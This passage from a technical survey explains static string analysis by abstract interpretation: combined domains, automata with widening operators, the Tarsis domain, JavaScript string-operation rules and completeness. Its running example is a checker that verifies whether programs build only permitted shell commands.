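An analysis can keep several descriptions of the same variable. In a direct product, the analysis computes each domain's description separately, and the combination covers only the strings that fit all of them. For Program A, combining character inclusion with prefixes gives the strings that start with `ls` and contain only spaces, digits and the letters `d`, `i`, `r`, `l` and `s`. This excludes both `dir0 ls`, which character inclusion alone allows, and `ls; rm notes`, which the prefix domain alone allows.

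The remaining errors are in where spaces go, as in `lsdir`. An operator could make Program A pass by relaxing the target language to `ls[ a-z0-9]*`, but that would also permit `lsblk`, a separate Linux command that lists storage devices. An operator using an analysis that takes little compute may therefore be tempted to loosen the policy.

A direct product loses information because it doesn't use one part to refine another. Suppose that one part limits the length to between 0 and 3, while another records that `a`, `b` and `c` must occur and `d` may occur. Three different required characters need a length of at least 3, and a length of at most 3 leaves no room for `d`. The only possible strings are the six orderings of `abc`, but neither part records this. A reduced product replaces each combined description with the most precise one that describes the same strings, which here has a length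 of exactly 3 and no `d`.

The definition is short, but programming it is hard. One approach, which goes back to Granger, writes a translator for each ordered pair of domains and applies the translators until nothing improves. For n domains this takes n(n − 1) translators, or 132 for twelve domains. Even perfect translators can miss a contradiction that involves three domains at once. Søndergaard gives an example over the alphabet {a, b, c, d}, where a string must

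- have five or six characters,
- contain all four letters,
- start with `ab` and end with `aba`.

A string can meet any two of these conditions but not all three, because `c` and `d` have to fit between `ab` and `aba`, which takes at least seven characters. Since any two are compatible, translating between pairs changes nothing, and the analysis treats an impossible case as possible.

Amadini and colleagues propose a reference domain, which is more expressive than the other domains and is used only to exchange information between them. The analysis translates each domain's description of a string into the reference domain, intersects the results, and translates the intersection back into each domain. This requires two translators per domain, so 24 for twelve domains, and adding another domain doesn't change the existing translators.

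Two domains can exchange facts to derive values that neither could determine alone. Suppose an interval domain records that x ≥ 5 and 1 ≤ z ≤ 10, with no bounds on y, and a domain of linear equations records that 2x − y = 8 and x + 2z = 7. Combining x ≥ 5 with x + 2z = 7 gives z ≤ 1. Since z is also at least 1, z = 1, so x = 5 and y = 2. The reference domain used for this exchange consists of convex polyhedra, which are sets of points defined by linear inequalities. Analysers generally avoid running whole programs on polyhedra because it takes too much computation, but they can use them for the exchange.

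Regular languages can play the same role for strings. In one of Søndergaard's examples, the component domains record that a string starts with `ab`, ends with `ba`, has at most three characters and uses only `a`, `b` and `c`. Intersecting the corresponding automata leaves only `aba`, so the constant domain, which started at top (no information), can be refined to that exact string.

A combination of domains that take little computation can also be more precise than an automaton that needs widening. Søndergaard considers a loop that starts with `aaa` and adds another `a` only if the length is below 4. At the loop's entry, these domains record that the string contains only `a` and has length 3 or 4, so it can only be `aaa` or `aaaa`. A further pass changes nothing. The automaton widenings he tries on the same loop allow unlimited runs of `a`.

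String domains also need numeric information, such as where a substring begins and ends, to describe the result of a substring operation. Designers usually define a string domain together with one particular numeric domain, which makes either one laborious to replace. *Whole-value analysis by abstract interpretation* (Negrini, 2025) has the domains exchange equations and inequalities in a common format. A string domain can then use constraints on a start position whether they come from a domain of constants or of intervals, and the proof that its operations are sound remains valid when the numeric domain changes.

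### Mistakes in the operations

The number of operations grows with the number of domains. People usually write these operations by hand, and a single mistake can make an analysis unsound. For example, Amadini and colleagues describe the substring from position i to position j as having exactly j − i + 1 characters, which is correct if both positions lie inside the string. In JavaScript, `"abc".substring(1, 9)` covers a range of eight characters but returns only two, so an analyser that copied the rule unchanged would miss real strings.

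Kalita, Muduli and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers*, generate these operations automatically. Their tool, Amurth, takes a definition of the real operation, a definition of the domain and a small language in which to write the answer. It proposes a candidate and looks for a possible result that the candidate leaves out. If it finds one, every later candidate must include that result. It also looks for values that a more precise candidate could exclude. Even the absolute value of a number in an interval [l, r] requires a fairly intricate formula:

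[max(max(0, l), −r), max(−l, r)].

Kalita and colleagues compared Amurth's operations with those in two existing analysers and found that four of the existing operations were unsound. For a checker of untrusted code, an unsound operation is worse than a coarse domain, because it can let a forbidden command through.

### A comparison on 72 programs

Søndergaard was also part of a team that tested a dozen string domains on JavaScript programs in 2017. They extended the SAFE analyzer so that a user can select any domain or direct product of domains, and ran it on 72 programs: 61 from a tutorial for the JavaScript library jQuery and 11 from the JSAI project, including seven Firefox add-ons. SAFE's analysis is sound only if its domain can represent a single exact string, so they added the constant domain to those that could not.

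They measured precision by counting three kinds of ambiguity: references that might lead to more than one object, calls that might reach more than one function, and property accesses where the property name could be any of infinitely many strings. If the analysis became too imprecise, for instance with more than 20 possible targets for one call, they stopped it and recorded a failure. They then compared the domains in pairs on each program, awarding one point for the lower count and half a point for a tie.

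The best result came from a product of three simple domains: character inclusion, SAFE's division into numbers and non-numbers, and sets of up to three strings. It matched the product of all the domains and beat an earlier hybrid by Madsen and Andreasen, which used string hashes instead of SAFE's number categories. A hash domain sorts strings into numbered buckets, which can prove that two strings differ but reveals little else about them. Allowing sets of up to 128 strings brought no improvement.

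The domains of TAJS, SAFE and JSAI did well on the JSAI programs and poorly on the jQuery ones. The team attributed this to concatenation with unknown strings, which jQuery uses to generate a property name. When an unknown string is appended to a constant, these domains lose the constant, but the character inclusion domain still records which characters it contributed. The prefix and suffix domains scored badly, partly because they record nothing about a string's interior and lose all information on an empty string.

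Even with the winning combination, the analysis failed on about 44% of the programs. This matters for checking commands too, since an analyser that can't determine which function a call reaches may not be able to identify which calls are sinks. The scores are a weak guide to choosing a domain for a target grammar, because they count ambiguous objects, calls and property names and don't directly measure whether the analysis can establish that a command starts with `ls`. On Program A, the winning combination would still include `dir0 ls` among the possible commands.

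### Word equations

A more recent domain brings several of these ideas together. Nepeivoda and Afanasyev (2025), in *Abstract String Domain Defined with Word Equations as a Reduced Product*, describe a program's string Z by equations between pieces of text. X and Y stand for arbitrary strings:

- Z = `ls`Y means that Z starts with `ls`.
- Z = X`0` means that Z ends with `0`.
- Z = X`dir`Y means that Z contains `dir`.

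These equations act as lower bounds because they specify what the string must contain. A disequality such as Z ≠ X`;`Y, required for every X and Y, acts as an upper bound because it means that Z contains no semicolon. Upper bounds are hard to join. For example, if strings consist only of `a` and `b`, one branch of a program might rule out the substring `ab` and the other might rule out `ba`. A string from either branch then cannot contain `aba`, `abba`, `abbba` and so on, and no finite list of forbidden substrings describes the combined set exactly.

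Nepeivoda and Afanasyev therefore keep upper bounds only for strings over a one-letter alphabet, where a string is determined by its length. The analysis can still check for semicolons by deleting every other character and bounding the length of what is left. If that length is always zero, the original string has no semicolons. The domain can thus record both the prefix `ls` and the fact that character inclusion established about Program A.

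The domain uses information about a string's text to refine information about its length, and vice versa, as in a reduced product. If a string starts with `a`, contains `ba` and has exactly three characters, it must be `aba`. Finding the most precise combination is NP-hard in general, because it includes finding the shortest string that contains several given pieces. The domain therefore uses a partial reduction, which is faster to compute.

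It also separately tracks whether a string may be empty, which avoids the weakness of the prefix-suffix domain. In one of their JavaScript examples, `y` is either empty or starts with `<tag>`, so its length is either 0 or at least 5. Inside a branch that runs only if `y` is non-empty, the analysis concludes that `y` has a fifth character and that the code for handling a missing one can never run. They demonstrate what the domain can express on three short programs of this kind, but not how it performs on larger code.

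X and Y stand for unknown parts of a single string, so the equations do not connect one program variable with another. Like the grammars, this domain therefore cannot record that two copies of a file name match. That requires a relational domain, which keeps facts about several variables at once. *Relational String Abstract Domains*, by Arceri, Olliaro and colleagues, describes domains of this kind.

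## Finite automata as abstract values, and loops

Describing Program A's commands requires one repetition inside another, which the domain of all regular languages can express but none of the compact domains in the table can. An analysis that uses the domain of regular languages keeps a finite automaton for every string variable at each point in the program. *Static Analysis for ECMAScript String Manipulation Programs* (Arceri, Mastroeni and Xu, 2020) defines such an analysis for a small language modelled on JavaScript.

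### The domain and its costs

The basic operations are standard in automata theory. The join of two automata accepts every string that either one accepts. One automaton is below another in the order if its language is included in the other's. The top element accepts every string. To concatenate two automata, the analysis connects each accepting state of the first to the start state of the second with a transition that reads no character. The result accepts exactly the strings formed by a string from the first language followed by one from the second, so concatenation loses no precision.

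Regular languages are also closed under intersection and complement, and Søndergaard notes that closure under complement is rare among abstract domains. This closure is useful for branches because, on the path where Program C's test fails, the analysis can intersect the automaton for `name` with the complement of `[a-z]+`.

If the exact set of strings isn't regular, it has no best description in this domain. Any regular language that contains the set must also contain some extra string. Removing that string leaves a smaller regular language that still contains the set, and this step can be repeated forever. The analysis can still be sound, but its designer has to decide how closely to approximate the set.

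Precision takes a lot of computation. Inclusion tests need deterministic automata, which have at most one next state for each character, and making an automaton deterministic can enlarge it exponentially. For example, a nondeterministic automaton for "any text, then a semicolon, then exactly nine more characters" needs 11 states. A deterministic one needs 1,024 because it has to track which of the last ten characters were semicolons. Joins and intersections can also produce automata as large as the product of the two input sizes. Arceri and colleagues reduce each automaton to the smallest equivalent one with an algorithm that is exponential in the worst case, though they report that it is very fast on average.

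Loops add a further problem. If the text of `i` is a run of digits, the description of `cmd` at the top of Program A's loop grows with every pass:

- `ls`
- `ls( dir[0-9]+)?`
- `ls( dir[0-9]+){0,2}`
- `ls( dir[0-9]+){0,3}`

and so on. (The question mark means "at most once", and `{0,2}` means "at most twice".) This is an infinite ascending chain: each language is strictly larger than the one before, and the analysis never settles.

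### Widening

A widening operator ∇ combines the old description of a value with a new one, and it has to meet two conditions:

- The result covers both descriptions, so a ⊑ a ∇ b and b ⊑ a ∇ b.
- For any sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …, the sequence b₁ = a₁, bᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ ∇ aᵢ₊₁ stops changing after finitely many steps.

The first condition keeps the analysis sound, and the second ensures that it terminates. For automata, the usual method is to merge states. Merging preserves every path through the automaton, so it still accepts every string it accepted before. If the merged states lay on one path, merging them also creates a loop, and the automaton then accepts longer strings that repeat the part between those states.

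The operators differ in which states they merge. Søndergaard compares three of them on the `aaa` loop that a combination of simple domains could handle without widening:

```
x = "aaa"
while (*)
  if (length(x) < 4) x = "a" + x
```

Before the first pass the analysis has the upper automaton below, and after it the lower one. Stars mark accepting states.

```
old:  A -a-> B -a-> C -a-> D*
new:  1 -a-> 2 -a-> 3 -a-> 4 -a-> 5*
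```

*Widening Arithmetic Automata*, by Bartzis and Bultan, introduced their operator for automata that represent sets of integers in binary. It links an old state to a new state if exactly the same strings lead from both to acceptance. This gives the links A–2, B–3, C–4 and D–5, since the states in each pair are the same number of letters from acceptance. The operator also links two states if the same string can reach both from the start states of their automata. Søndergaard's version applies this second rule only when neither state accepts, so it adds A–1, B–2 and C–3 but not D–4. The links form a chain from 1 through A, 2, B, 3 and C to 4, so states 1 to 4 merge into one. On an `a`, the merged state can return to itself or move on to 5. The resulting automaton accepts one or more `a`s.

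Bartzis and Bultan's own definition gives a tighter result. Their second rule leaves out only the sink state, from which no string leads to acceptance. They also compare the old automaton with the union of old and new. The union has the same five states as the new automaton, but states 4 and 5 both accept. State D now links to 5, because neither can accept anything further, and to 4, because `aaa` leads to both. Only 4 and 5 merge, and the result accepts three or more `a`s.

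*Widening for Automata* (D'silva, 2006) constructs a family of operators from relations between states. One of them, k-tails, links two states if the same strings of at most k characters lead from them to acceptance. With k = 1, there are no such strings for A, B, 1, 2 or 3, because each is at least two letters from acceptance. States 1, 2 and 3 therefore merge, while 4 and 5 stay separate. The resulting automaton accepts two or more `a`s.

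Arceri and colleagues use the same test, with the length limit called n, but compare the old automaton with the union, as *SEA* (2017) does. In the union, state 3 is only one letter away from accepting, because state 4 accepts. With n = 1, only states 1 and 2 merge. State 4 accepts both immediately and after one more `a`. No old state does both, so state 4 has no link. The result again accepts two or more `a`s.

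| Operator | Compares `aaa` with | Merges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartzis–Bultan, Søndergaard's version | `aaaa` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | one or more `a`s |
| Bartzis–Bultan, original | `aaa` or `aaaa` | 4, 5 | three or more `a`s |
| k-tails, k = 1 | `aaaa` | 1, 2, 3 | two or more `a`s |
| Arceri and colleagues, n = 1 | `aaa` or `aaaa` | 1, 2 | two or more `a`s |

With n = 2, the operator of Arceri and colleagues merges nothing here. If the analysis also uses the length test, its final result contains exactly the strings `aaa` and `aaaa`.

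Taking the union first matters for soundness. Suppose the old automaton accepts only `ls` and the new one only `pwd`. Merging states of the new automaton cannot produce a string containing `l`, so the result would miss `ls` and break the first condition. Comparing with the union avoids this because the union already accepts `ls`.

### Which operators guarantee an end

All four results are stable on this loop, since another pass adds no strings, but that doesn't show that every loop will converge. Bartzis and Bultan state that their operator does not guarantee convergence. They describe a variant that does, in which the second rule also covers the sink. The widened automaton then never has more states than the smaller of the two it came from. Only finitely many automata of a given size exist, and the language grows at each step, so the process must stop. They chose not to use the variant because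 it was usually too coarse to prove anything.

The argument for termination with the n-character test is that a finite alphabet allows only finitely many sets of strings of length n or less. There are therefore only finitely many kinds of state, and the operator merges states of the same kind once that kind occurs in the old automaton. Arceri and colleagues credit D'silva with a proof that this version always converges. Søndergaard says more cautiously that the guarantees in this family depend on various parameters. Only the last operator in the table has a claimed proof of termination, and the original Bartzis–Bultan operator definitely has no guarantee.

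Even a proof of termination does not give a useful time limit, because with 128 characters and n = 1 there are already 2¹²⁹ possible kinds of state. A checker can limit the running time by switching to top after a fixed number of passes, although this will usually lead to rejection.

### Program A

With n = 3, the analysis of Program A converges quickly under the operator of Arceri and colleagues. After the first pass, the description of `cmd` is `ls( dir[0-9]+)?`, whose automaton has eight states. The second pass appends another entry, and the automaton for the union, `ls( dir[0-9]+){0,2}`, has 13 states. The five extra states read the second entry just as the earlier ones read the first.

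The operator now compares which strings of up to three characters each state can accept. After the space that begins an entry, the answer is none, because `dir0` has four characters. This holds for both entries, so these two states merge. The states after the `d` can both accept `ir` and a digit, so they merge too, and so on through the digits. The result has eight states again:

```
0 -l-> 1 -s-> 2* -space-> 3 -d-> 4 -i-> 5 -r-> 6 -digit-> 7*
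7* -digit-> 7*
7* -space-> 3
```

This automaton is the same as the one after the first pass except for a new arrow from state 7 back to state 3. It accepts `ls( dir[0-9]+)*`. A third pass adds an entry to each of these strings, but the automaton already accepts the longer strings, so the analysis has reached a fixpoint. Every string the automaton accepts is in the target language.

The outcome depends on n, as hand calculation with smaller values shows:

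| n | States merged within an entry | Result | Inside the target language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the start, and those after the space, `d` and `di` | includes `r0` | no |
| 2 | those after the space and after `d` | `ls( d*ir[0-9]+)*` | yes |
| 3 | none | `ls( dir[0-9]+)*` | yes |

With n = 1, the start of the command merges with the middle of the word `dir`, so the automaton accepts commands that don't begin with `ls`, and the check raises a false alarm. With n = 2, the automaton still accepts strings that Program A never sends, such as `ls ir0`, but all of them are permitted.

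The grammar method produces the same description as n = 3 without any passes, because the Mohri–Nederhof transformation leaves Program A's grammar unchanged. Automata do better on the variant that trims the command in every round, where the Java analyser of Christensen and colleagues raises a false alarm. An automaton analysis applies `trim` to the current description on each pass. Trimming doesn't change the description here, so the analysis still reaches `ls( dir[0-9]+)*`.

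Analysers can also delay widening. Bartzis and Bultan run a chosen number of exact passes first and report that running more is likely to give better results. If Program A's loop could run at most three times, and the analysis used that limit, it could describe the program's commands with enough exact passes and no widening.

### Automata in JavaScript analysis

Arceri and colleagues tried their analyser on a function that turns railway data such as `MANay781;Manchester` into `MAN: Manchester`. For input in that format, the analyser established that each result is three capital letters followed by a colon and some text. They note that TAJS would lose all information about the returned string.

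Their other main example is a malicious script that hides the command `new ActiveXObject(WScript.Shell)`. The script spreads the letters out among filler characters, and loops pick out every second character. Widening loses the order of the letters, so where the program builds `ActiveX`, the automaton accepts sequences of those letters and the filler `Y` in any order. The automaton still accepts the real command, as soundness requires, but a program that assembled harmless text this way would probably cause a false alarm.

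*Precise String Analysis for JavaScript Programs Using Automata* (2019) extends the approach to the full JavaScript language, using an automaton to represent the strings each variable might hold. On a set of JavaScript benchmarks, it was more precise than analysers that track only constant strings. The gain was largest for dynamic property access, such as `obj[y]`.

### Reading whole strings at a time

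Automata over single characters become slow when programs combine long constants with unknown text. *Tarsis*, by Negrini, Arceri and colleagues, uses automata whose transitions each read a whole string. The alphabet consists of the finite set of substrings of the program's string constants, plus a special symbol T for "any possible string". A constant such as `"id = "` then takes one transition instead of five. An unknown string also takes one transition, whereas a character automaton needs a state with a separate loop for each character in the alphabet.

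This changes what widening compares, because n now counts symbols. Negrini and colleagues consider a loop that appends `id = ` and an unknown value `v` on each iteration. With n = 2, the comparison covers a whole entry (the constant and the value), so widening merges the state before an entry with the state after it. The resulting two-state loop accepts `(id = T)*`. When the symbols are single characters, a small n can merge states in the middle of a word, as it did in Program A.

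They implemented Tarsis in GoLiSA, an analyser for the programming language Go, and compared it with five other domains on four short programs. One cuts a piece out of a string, one appends an unknown value and an exclamation mark in a loop, one joins an array of names into a list, and one counts how often `th` occurs in a text. Each contains assertions that the analyser should classify as always true, never true or uncertain. The table shows how many programs each domain handled correctly and how long the analysis took:

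| Domain | Correct | Substring | Loop | Name list | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0 of 4 | 5 ms | 28 ms | 1.5 s | 129 ms |
| Suffix | 0 of 4 | 5 ms | 32 ms | 1.6 s | 110 ms |
| Character inclusion | 1 of 4 | 4 ms | 45 ms | 1.6 s | 138 ms |
| Bricks | 1 of 4 | 8 ms | 78 ms | 3.9 s | 345 ms |
| Character automata | 4 of 4 | 11 ms | 20.9 s | 22 min 38 s | 9.2 s |
| Tarsis | 4 of 4 | 7 ms | 443 ms | 12.4 s | 123 ms |

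For the loop, Tarsis inferred `Repeat: (T!)*`, while the character automaton lost the exclamation marks. In the counting program, both automaton domains showed that the count is 2 or 3.

Negrini and colleagues also timed 12 operations, each on 100 sets of randomly generated automata, with a limit of 30 seconds. Tarsis exceeded the limit twice and the character automata 137 times. Where both finished, Tarsis was about 98 times as fast at widening and 921 times as fast at testing inclusion, but less than twice as fast at finding the position of a substring. The test inputs suited Tarsis, because they generated them as Tarsis automata, with strings of up to ten characters on each transition, and then converted them to character automata.

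During this work they found that the character domain's `trim` operation was unsound, although Arceri and colleagues had published a proof that it was sound. The operation removes leading spaces by deleting the spaces that the automaton reads in its start state. If a loop returns to that state, `trim` also deletes spaces from the middle of the string. For repetitions of ` a `, it returned only unbroken runs of `a` and missed the correct result for two repetitions, which has spaces between the letters.

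Tarsis as published doesn't suit Program A. The program's string constants are `"ls"` and `" dir"`, so the alphabet has no digits, and Tarsis would have to describe the text of `i` as T. The resulting description, `ls( dirT)*`, covers `ls dir; rm notes`, which causes a false alarm. Negrini and colleagues acknowledge that the Java analyser of Christensen and colleagues can describe ranges of characters, such as the digits of a number, which Tarsis can't, but they consider that approach more complex and less efficient. Adding the ten digits to the alphabet would keep it finite and allow `ls( dir[0-9]+)*`.

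## JavaScript's string operations, conversions and tests

Program A only appends text, and automata handle concatenation exactly. Generated JavaScript also cuts and searches strings, replaces parts of them and mixes them with numbers. An analysis needs a rule for each of these operations that covers everything the operation can do in JavaScript, including the odd cases.

### Cutting and searching

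`s.substring(i, j)` returns the characters of `s` from position i up to, but not including, position j, counting from 0. *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages* computes this for a whole regular language L with two standard constructions. SU(L, i) holds what is left of the strings in L after their first i characters, so SU({abc, hello}, 2) is {c, llo}. The right quotient RQ(L, M) holds every string that becomes a member of L when some string from M follows it. For i < j and k = j − i, the result is

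(RQ(SU(L, i), SU(L, j)) ∩ Σ^k) ∪ (SU(L, i) ∩ Σ^(<k)),

where Σ^k contains all strings of k characters and Σ^(<k) all shorter ones. The left half collects pieces of full length, and the right half covers strings that end before position j. If L contains `hello`, `bc` and all runs of `a`, then `substring(1, 3)` gives `el`, `c`, `a`, `aa` and the empty string, with nothing lost.

`charAt(i)` is the special case `substring(i, i + 1)`. TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, specifies the empty string as the result when position i doesn't exist. Arceri and colleagues reuse the substring rule here and state that it is exact, but as printed it misses this case. SU({a}, 5) is the empty set, because `a` has no first five characters to remove. Suppose that a program contains

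```
run("rm notes" + "a".charAt(5));
```

In JavaScript, the program sends `rm notes`. The printed rule produces no strings for the sink, and the empty set is a subset of every target language, so a checker that followed the rule would accept the program. The rule needs to add the empty string whenever L contains a string that is too short.

The analysis often has only a range for each position. For {lang, hello}, a start of 1 and an end of at least 3, the result is {an, ang, el, ell, ello}. If both positions are unknown, the result is every substring of every string in L. JavaScript swaps the arguments when the start is larger than the end, so `substring(5, j)` may return text from before position 5. Arceri and colleagues count more than 20 cases for ranges. In Program A, `cmd.substring(0, 2)` is always `ls`, but if the end is unknown, the description also includes `l`, which is not in the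 target language.

`indexOf` returns the position where a search string first occurs, or −1 if it doesn't occur. For each state of the automaton, the analysis checks whether the automaton can read the search string from that state. If so, it records the length of the longest path from the start to that state. If not, it records −1. It returns the range from the smallest to the largest recorded number. For `b` in {bcd, aaab}, the true answers are 0 and 3, but the analysis returns −1 to 3. The −1 appears because the automaton cannot read a `b` from some states, even though both strings contain one.

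This loss carries over to later operations. Cutting each of these strings just before its first `b` gives the empty string and `aaa`. With the range −1 to 3 for the cut position, and negative positions treated as 0, the analysis returns every prefix of up to three characters. These include `bcd`, so the analysis can no longer show that the result contains no `b`. Likewise, when a program cuts a file name at its first semicolon, the analysis cannot show that the result contains no semicolon.

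Other operations lose information mainly when the automaton contains a loop:

| Operation | Possible strings | Real result | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| `length` | `abc`, `hello` | 3 or 5 | 3 to 5 |
| `startsWith("a")` | two or more `a`s | true | true or false |
| `includes("a")` | two or more `a`s | true | true or false |
| `repeat(2)` | `a`, then any number of `b`s | two identical copies | any number of copies, not always identical |
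| `toLowerCase()` | any regular language | the lower-case versions | the same |

For `repeat(2)`, concatenating the automaton with itself would at least preserve the number of copies.

### Replacing text

The small language in *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages* has no `replace`. When the search text and the replacement are both fixed, a transducer of the kind Minamide uses for PHP gives the exact result, provided it follows JavaScript's rules. If the search text is an ordinary string, `replace` changes only the first occurrence, while `replaceAll` changes every occurrence. For example, `"a;b;c".replace(";", "")` returns `ab;c`, so modelling this call as removing every semicolon would be unsound.

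JavaScript also interprets the replacement text. The steps that TC39 (2020) sets out for `replaceAll` pass it through an operation called GetSubstitution, which expands certain codes. Code from the Chromium browser project shows three of them: `$&` inserts the matched text, and two similar codes insert the text before or after the match. Consider a program that tries to clean a name with

```
name = name.replaceAll(";", sub);
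```

If `sub` is `$&`, JavaScript replaces each semicolon with itself. An analysis that inserted `sub` literally would wrongly conclude that no semicolons remain. The analysis can treat the replacement as plain text only if it has shown that the text contains no dollar sign.

An unknown replacement also makes the analysis less precise. If `x` is either `b` or `c`, then `"aa".replaceAll("a", x)` gives `bb` or `cc`, but an automaton that substitutes the set {b, c} at each position also accepts `bc` and `cb`.

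### One variable, several types

A JavaScript variable can hold a number at one moment and a string the next, and the language converts between types without being asked. *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages* illustrates the difficulty with a short fragment:

```
if (y < 5) { x = "42"; } else { x = true; }
```

If the analysis can record only one type for each variable, `x` becomes top. The paper's analysis instead keeps a tuple with a separate description for each type: a range of integers, a set of truth values, an automaton for strings, and a mark for NaN, JavaScript's "not a number" value. After the fragment, the tuple for `x` records the string `42` and the truth value `true`, and rules out integers and NaN.

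When an operation needs a string, the analysis converts every part of the tuple and joins the results. If `x` can be `42` or `true`, appending it to `ls ` gives `ls 42` or `ls true`. A finite range of integers becomes the set of their decimal forms. When the analysis converts strings to numbers, an automaton that accepts only `7` and `42` becomes the range 7 to 42, and one that accepts no numeric strings becomes NaN. To convert a string to a truth value, the analysis checks only whether the string can be empty, since the empty string counts as false and all others as true.

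The tuple also helps with `+`, which adds numbers but joins strings. If `i` may be the number 1 or the string `1`, then `i + 1` is either the number 2 or the string `11`, and the analysis has to keep both results.

The paper's conversions are simpler than JavaScript's. They turn a string into a number only if it consists of digits with an optional sign, and return NaN for any other string. In JavaScript, `Number("1e3")` is 1,000 and `Number("")` is 0, so a checker for real programs has to use the language's own rules.

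### When a number's text is not a run of digits

Program A passes with the description `ls( dir[0-9]+)*`, which assumes that `i` prints as digits. This holds for every non-negative integer in the paper's language, where integers have no size limit and always print in full. JavaScript's numbers have limited precision. Under TC39's rules, whole numbers below 10²¹ print as plain digits, and larger ones print in scientific notation, starting with `1e+21` for 10²¹ itself. Infinity prints as `Infinity`.

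If the analysis establishes only that `i` is a whole number of at least 0, possibly infinite, a sound description of its text must include `1e+21` and `Infinity`. The target language allows neither the plus sign nor the capital letter, so the checker rejects Program A.

This is a false alarm. Program A adds 1 in each round, and adding 1 to a JavaScript number stops having any effect at 2⁵³, which has 16 digits, so the loop can never reach 10²¹. But the checker can't assume that whole numbers always print as digits, because a program that starts with 1 and multiplies by ten reaches `1e+21` in 21 rounds.

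A known limit on `n` removes the false alarm. Suppose an earlier line stops the program unless `n` is at most 1,000. Even if widening has stretched the range of `i` to infinity, the condition `i < n` restricts it to between 0 and 999 inside the loop, before `i` is converted to text. The text is then always one to three digits long, so Program A passes. Any limit up to 10²¹ would work. An analysis that models JavaScript's rounding could do without a limit on `n` by trying 2⁵³ as an upper bound for `i` and finding that `i` never exceeds it.

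### Objects that run code when converted

Objects have no fixed text. According to MDN, a reference site for web developers, JavaScript converts an object by calling its `valueOf` and `toString` methods, or a special conversion method if the object has one. The program can define these methods itself:

```
let name = { toString() { run("rm notes"); return "notes"; } };
cmd = cmd + " " + name;
```

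The concatenation on the second line also sends `rm notes` to the shell, so the analysis must treat any conversion of an object as a function call and look for sinks inside the function.

An object can also pass a test and then produce a different string. In Program C, the call to `test` converts `name` to a string, and the concatenation converts it again. If `name` were an object, its `toString` could return `notes` for the test and `notes; rm -r *` for the command. Program C reads `name` from a file as an ordinary string, so both conversions give the same result. A checker has to establish that they do before it relies on the test.

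### What a test adds to a description

If Program C's test, `/^[a-z]+$/.test(name)`, succeeds, the analysis intersects top with the language of the pattern, which leaves `[a-z]+` for `name`. If it fails, the program leaves `cmd` as it was. Where the paths meet, the description of the command is

`ls( dir[0-9]+)*( [a-z]+)?`

Every string it covers is in the target language. Once the digits in `i` are settled, Program C passes and Program B still fails.

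The same method works for any condition that a finite automaton can express. For example, after `name.includes(";")` returns false, the analysis can remove every string with a semicolon from the possible values of `name`. It cannot do this exactly for a comparison of two unknown strings, which needs a relational domain.

How much a test refines the description depends on its pattern. Without the anchors `^` and `$`, the test `/[a-z]+/.test(name)` succeeds if a lower-case letter occurs anywhere in the name. The description becomes `Σ*[a-z]Σ*`, which still includes `notes; rm -r *`, so the checker correctly rejects the program. Wassermann and Su found this mistake in a PHP application. A misplaced bar has a similar effect. The pattern `/^[a-z]+|[0-9]+$/` accepts any string that starts with a lower-case letter or ends in a digit.

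The meaning of `$` varies between languages. In JavaScript it matches only at the end of the string, unless the pattern has the multiline flag `m`. In Python it also matches just before a newline at the end of the string, according to the documentation page *re — Regular expression operations*. The Python pattern `^[a-z]+$` therefore accepts `notes` followed by a newline, and the correct refinement is `[a-z]+\n?`. A newline ends a shell command, so if the program then appends ` dir0`, the shell tries to run `dir0` as a second command. A checker that applied JavaScript's meaning of `$` to Python code would miss the second command. Python's `re.fullmatch` avoids the problem by requiring the pattern to match the whole string.

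With the multiline flag, `^` and `$` match at the start and end of each line in both languages, so one harmless line is enough for a string to pass the test, whatever its other lines contain.

When a test fails, an analysis can't always conclude that the string doesn't match the pattern. A JavaScript regular expression with the `g` flag stores the position where its last match ended, and the next test starts from there. If a program tests `notes` twice with the same `/^[a-z]+$/g` object, the first call succeeds and the second fails. An analysis that removed all strings matching `[a-z]+` from the variable's possible values after the second call would wrongly exclude `notes`.

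### Completeness

An operation is complete for a domain if describing its inputs costs nothing beyond the loss from describing its result. Write α(S) for the most precise description of a set S. For an operation f and its counterpart f♯ on descriptions, completeness means that

α(f(S)) = f♯(α(S)) for every set S.

The left side runs the real operation and then describes the result, while the right side describes the inputs first and works only with those descriptions. Soundness requires only that the right side include everything the left side describes.

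Arceri, Olliaro and colleagues (2021), in *Completeness of String Analysis for Dynamic Languages*, start with the signs of numbers. Signs are complete for multiplication, since the signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product. They are not complete for addition. Adding 2 to −1 or −2 gives 1 or 0, neither of which is negative, but the signs alone allow any result. (Sets that aren't regular have no most precise automaton, so for automata the papers use a related property: applying f♯ to a description a gives exactly the results of applying f to the strings in γ(a).)

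Adding descriptions to a domain can make it complete for an operation. For each description of a result, the method adds the largest set of inputs whose results all fit that description. It then adds all intersections. The resulting domain is called the complete shell.

Arceri and colleagues apply this to the string domain of TAJS and the conversion of strings to numbers, using a simplified language in which non-numeric strings convert to 0. TAJS describes {2.3, 3.4} as "not an unsigned integer". That description also covers `foo`, which converts to 0, so the analysis gives no information about the resulting number. The method adds a description for the strings that always convert to something other than an unsigned integer, which are the signed and fractional numbers. It then adds two more, one for non-numeric strings and one for strings that are either non-numeric or unsigned integers.

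In SAFE's domain, the category "numeric" is too broad to predict the result of concatenation. Joining `2.2` and `3` gives `2.23`, which is numeric, but joining `1.1` and `2.2` gives `1.12.2`, which is not. The domain's complete shell separates unsigned integers, unsigned fractions, signed numbers and the empty string.

The new descriptions can help with tests too. Suppose that `x` is `+1` or `+2` and the program checks that it doesn't contain `<script`. If the analysis describes `x` only as "not an unsigned integer", the check could pass or fail, so the analysis follows both branches. The description "signed or fractional number" rules out `<script`, so the analysis follows only the branch where the check passes.

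To measure the gain in precision, Arceri and colleagues analysed a program of about a dozen lines that sorts the characters of a string into two variables. They counted how many steps each description lies above the bottom of the domain and added the counts over all variables and program points, so a lower total means a more precise analysis. Refining the TAJS domain reduced the total from 54 to 44. This is one small program, and the score doesn't count false alarms.

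The refined operations still take constant time in these two cases, but completion doesn't guarantee this. Completing the sign domain for addition produces the interval domain, which needs widening. Completing the suffix domain for `substring` produces all sets of strings, which no analysis can use.

Completeness alone doesn't make a domain useful for checking commands. A domain whose only description is top is complete for every operation, because both sides of the equation are always top. The refined TAJS and SAFE domains still have no description for strings that start with `ls`.

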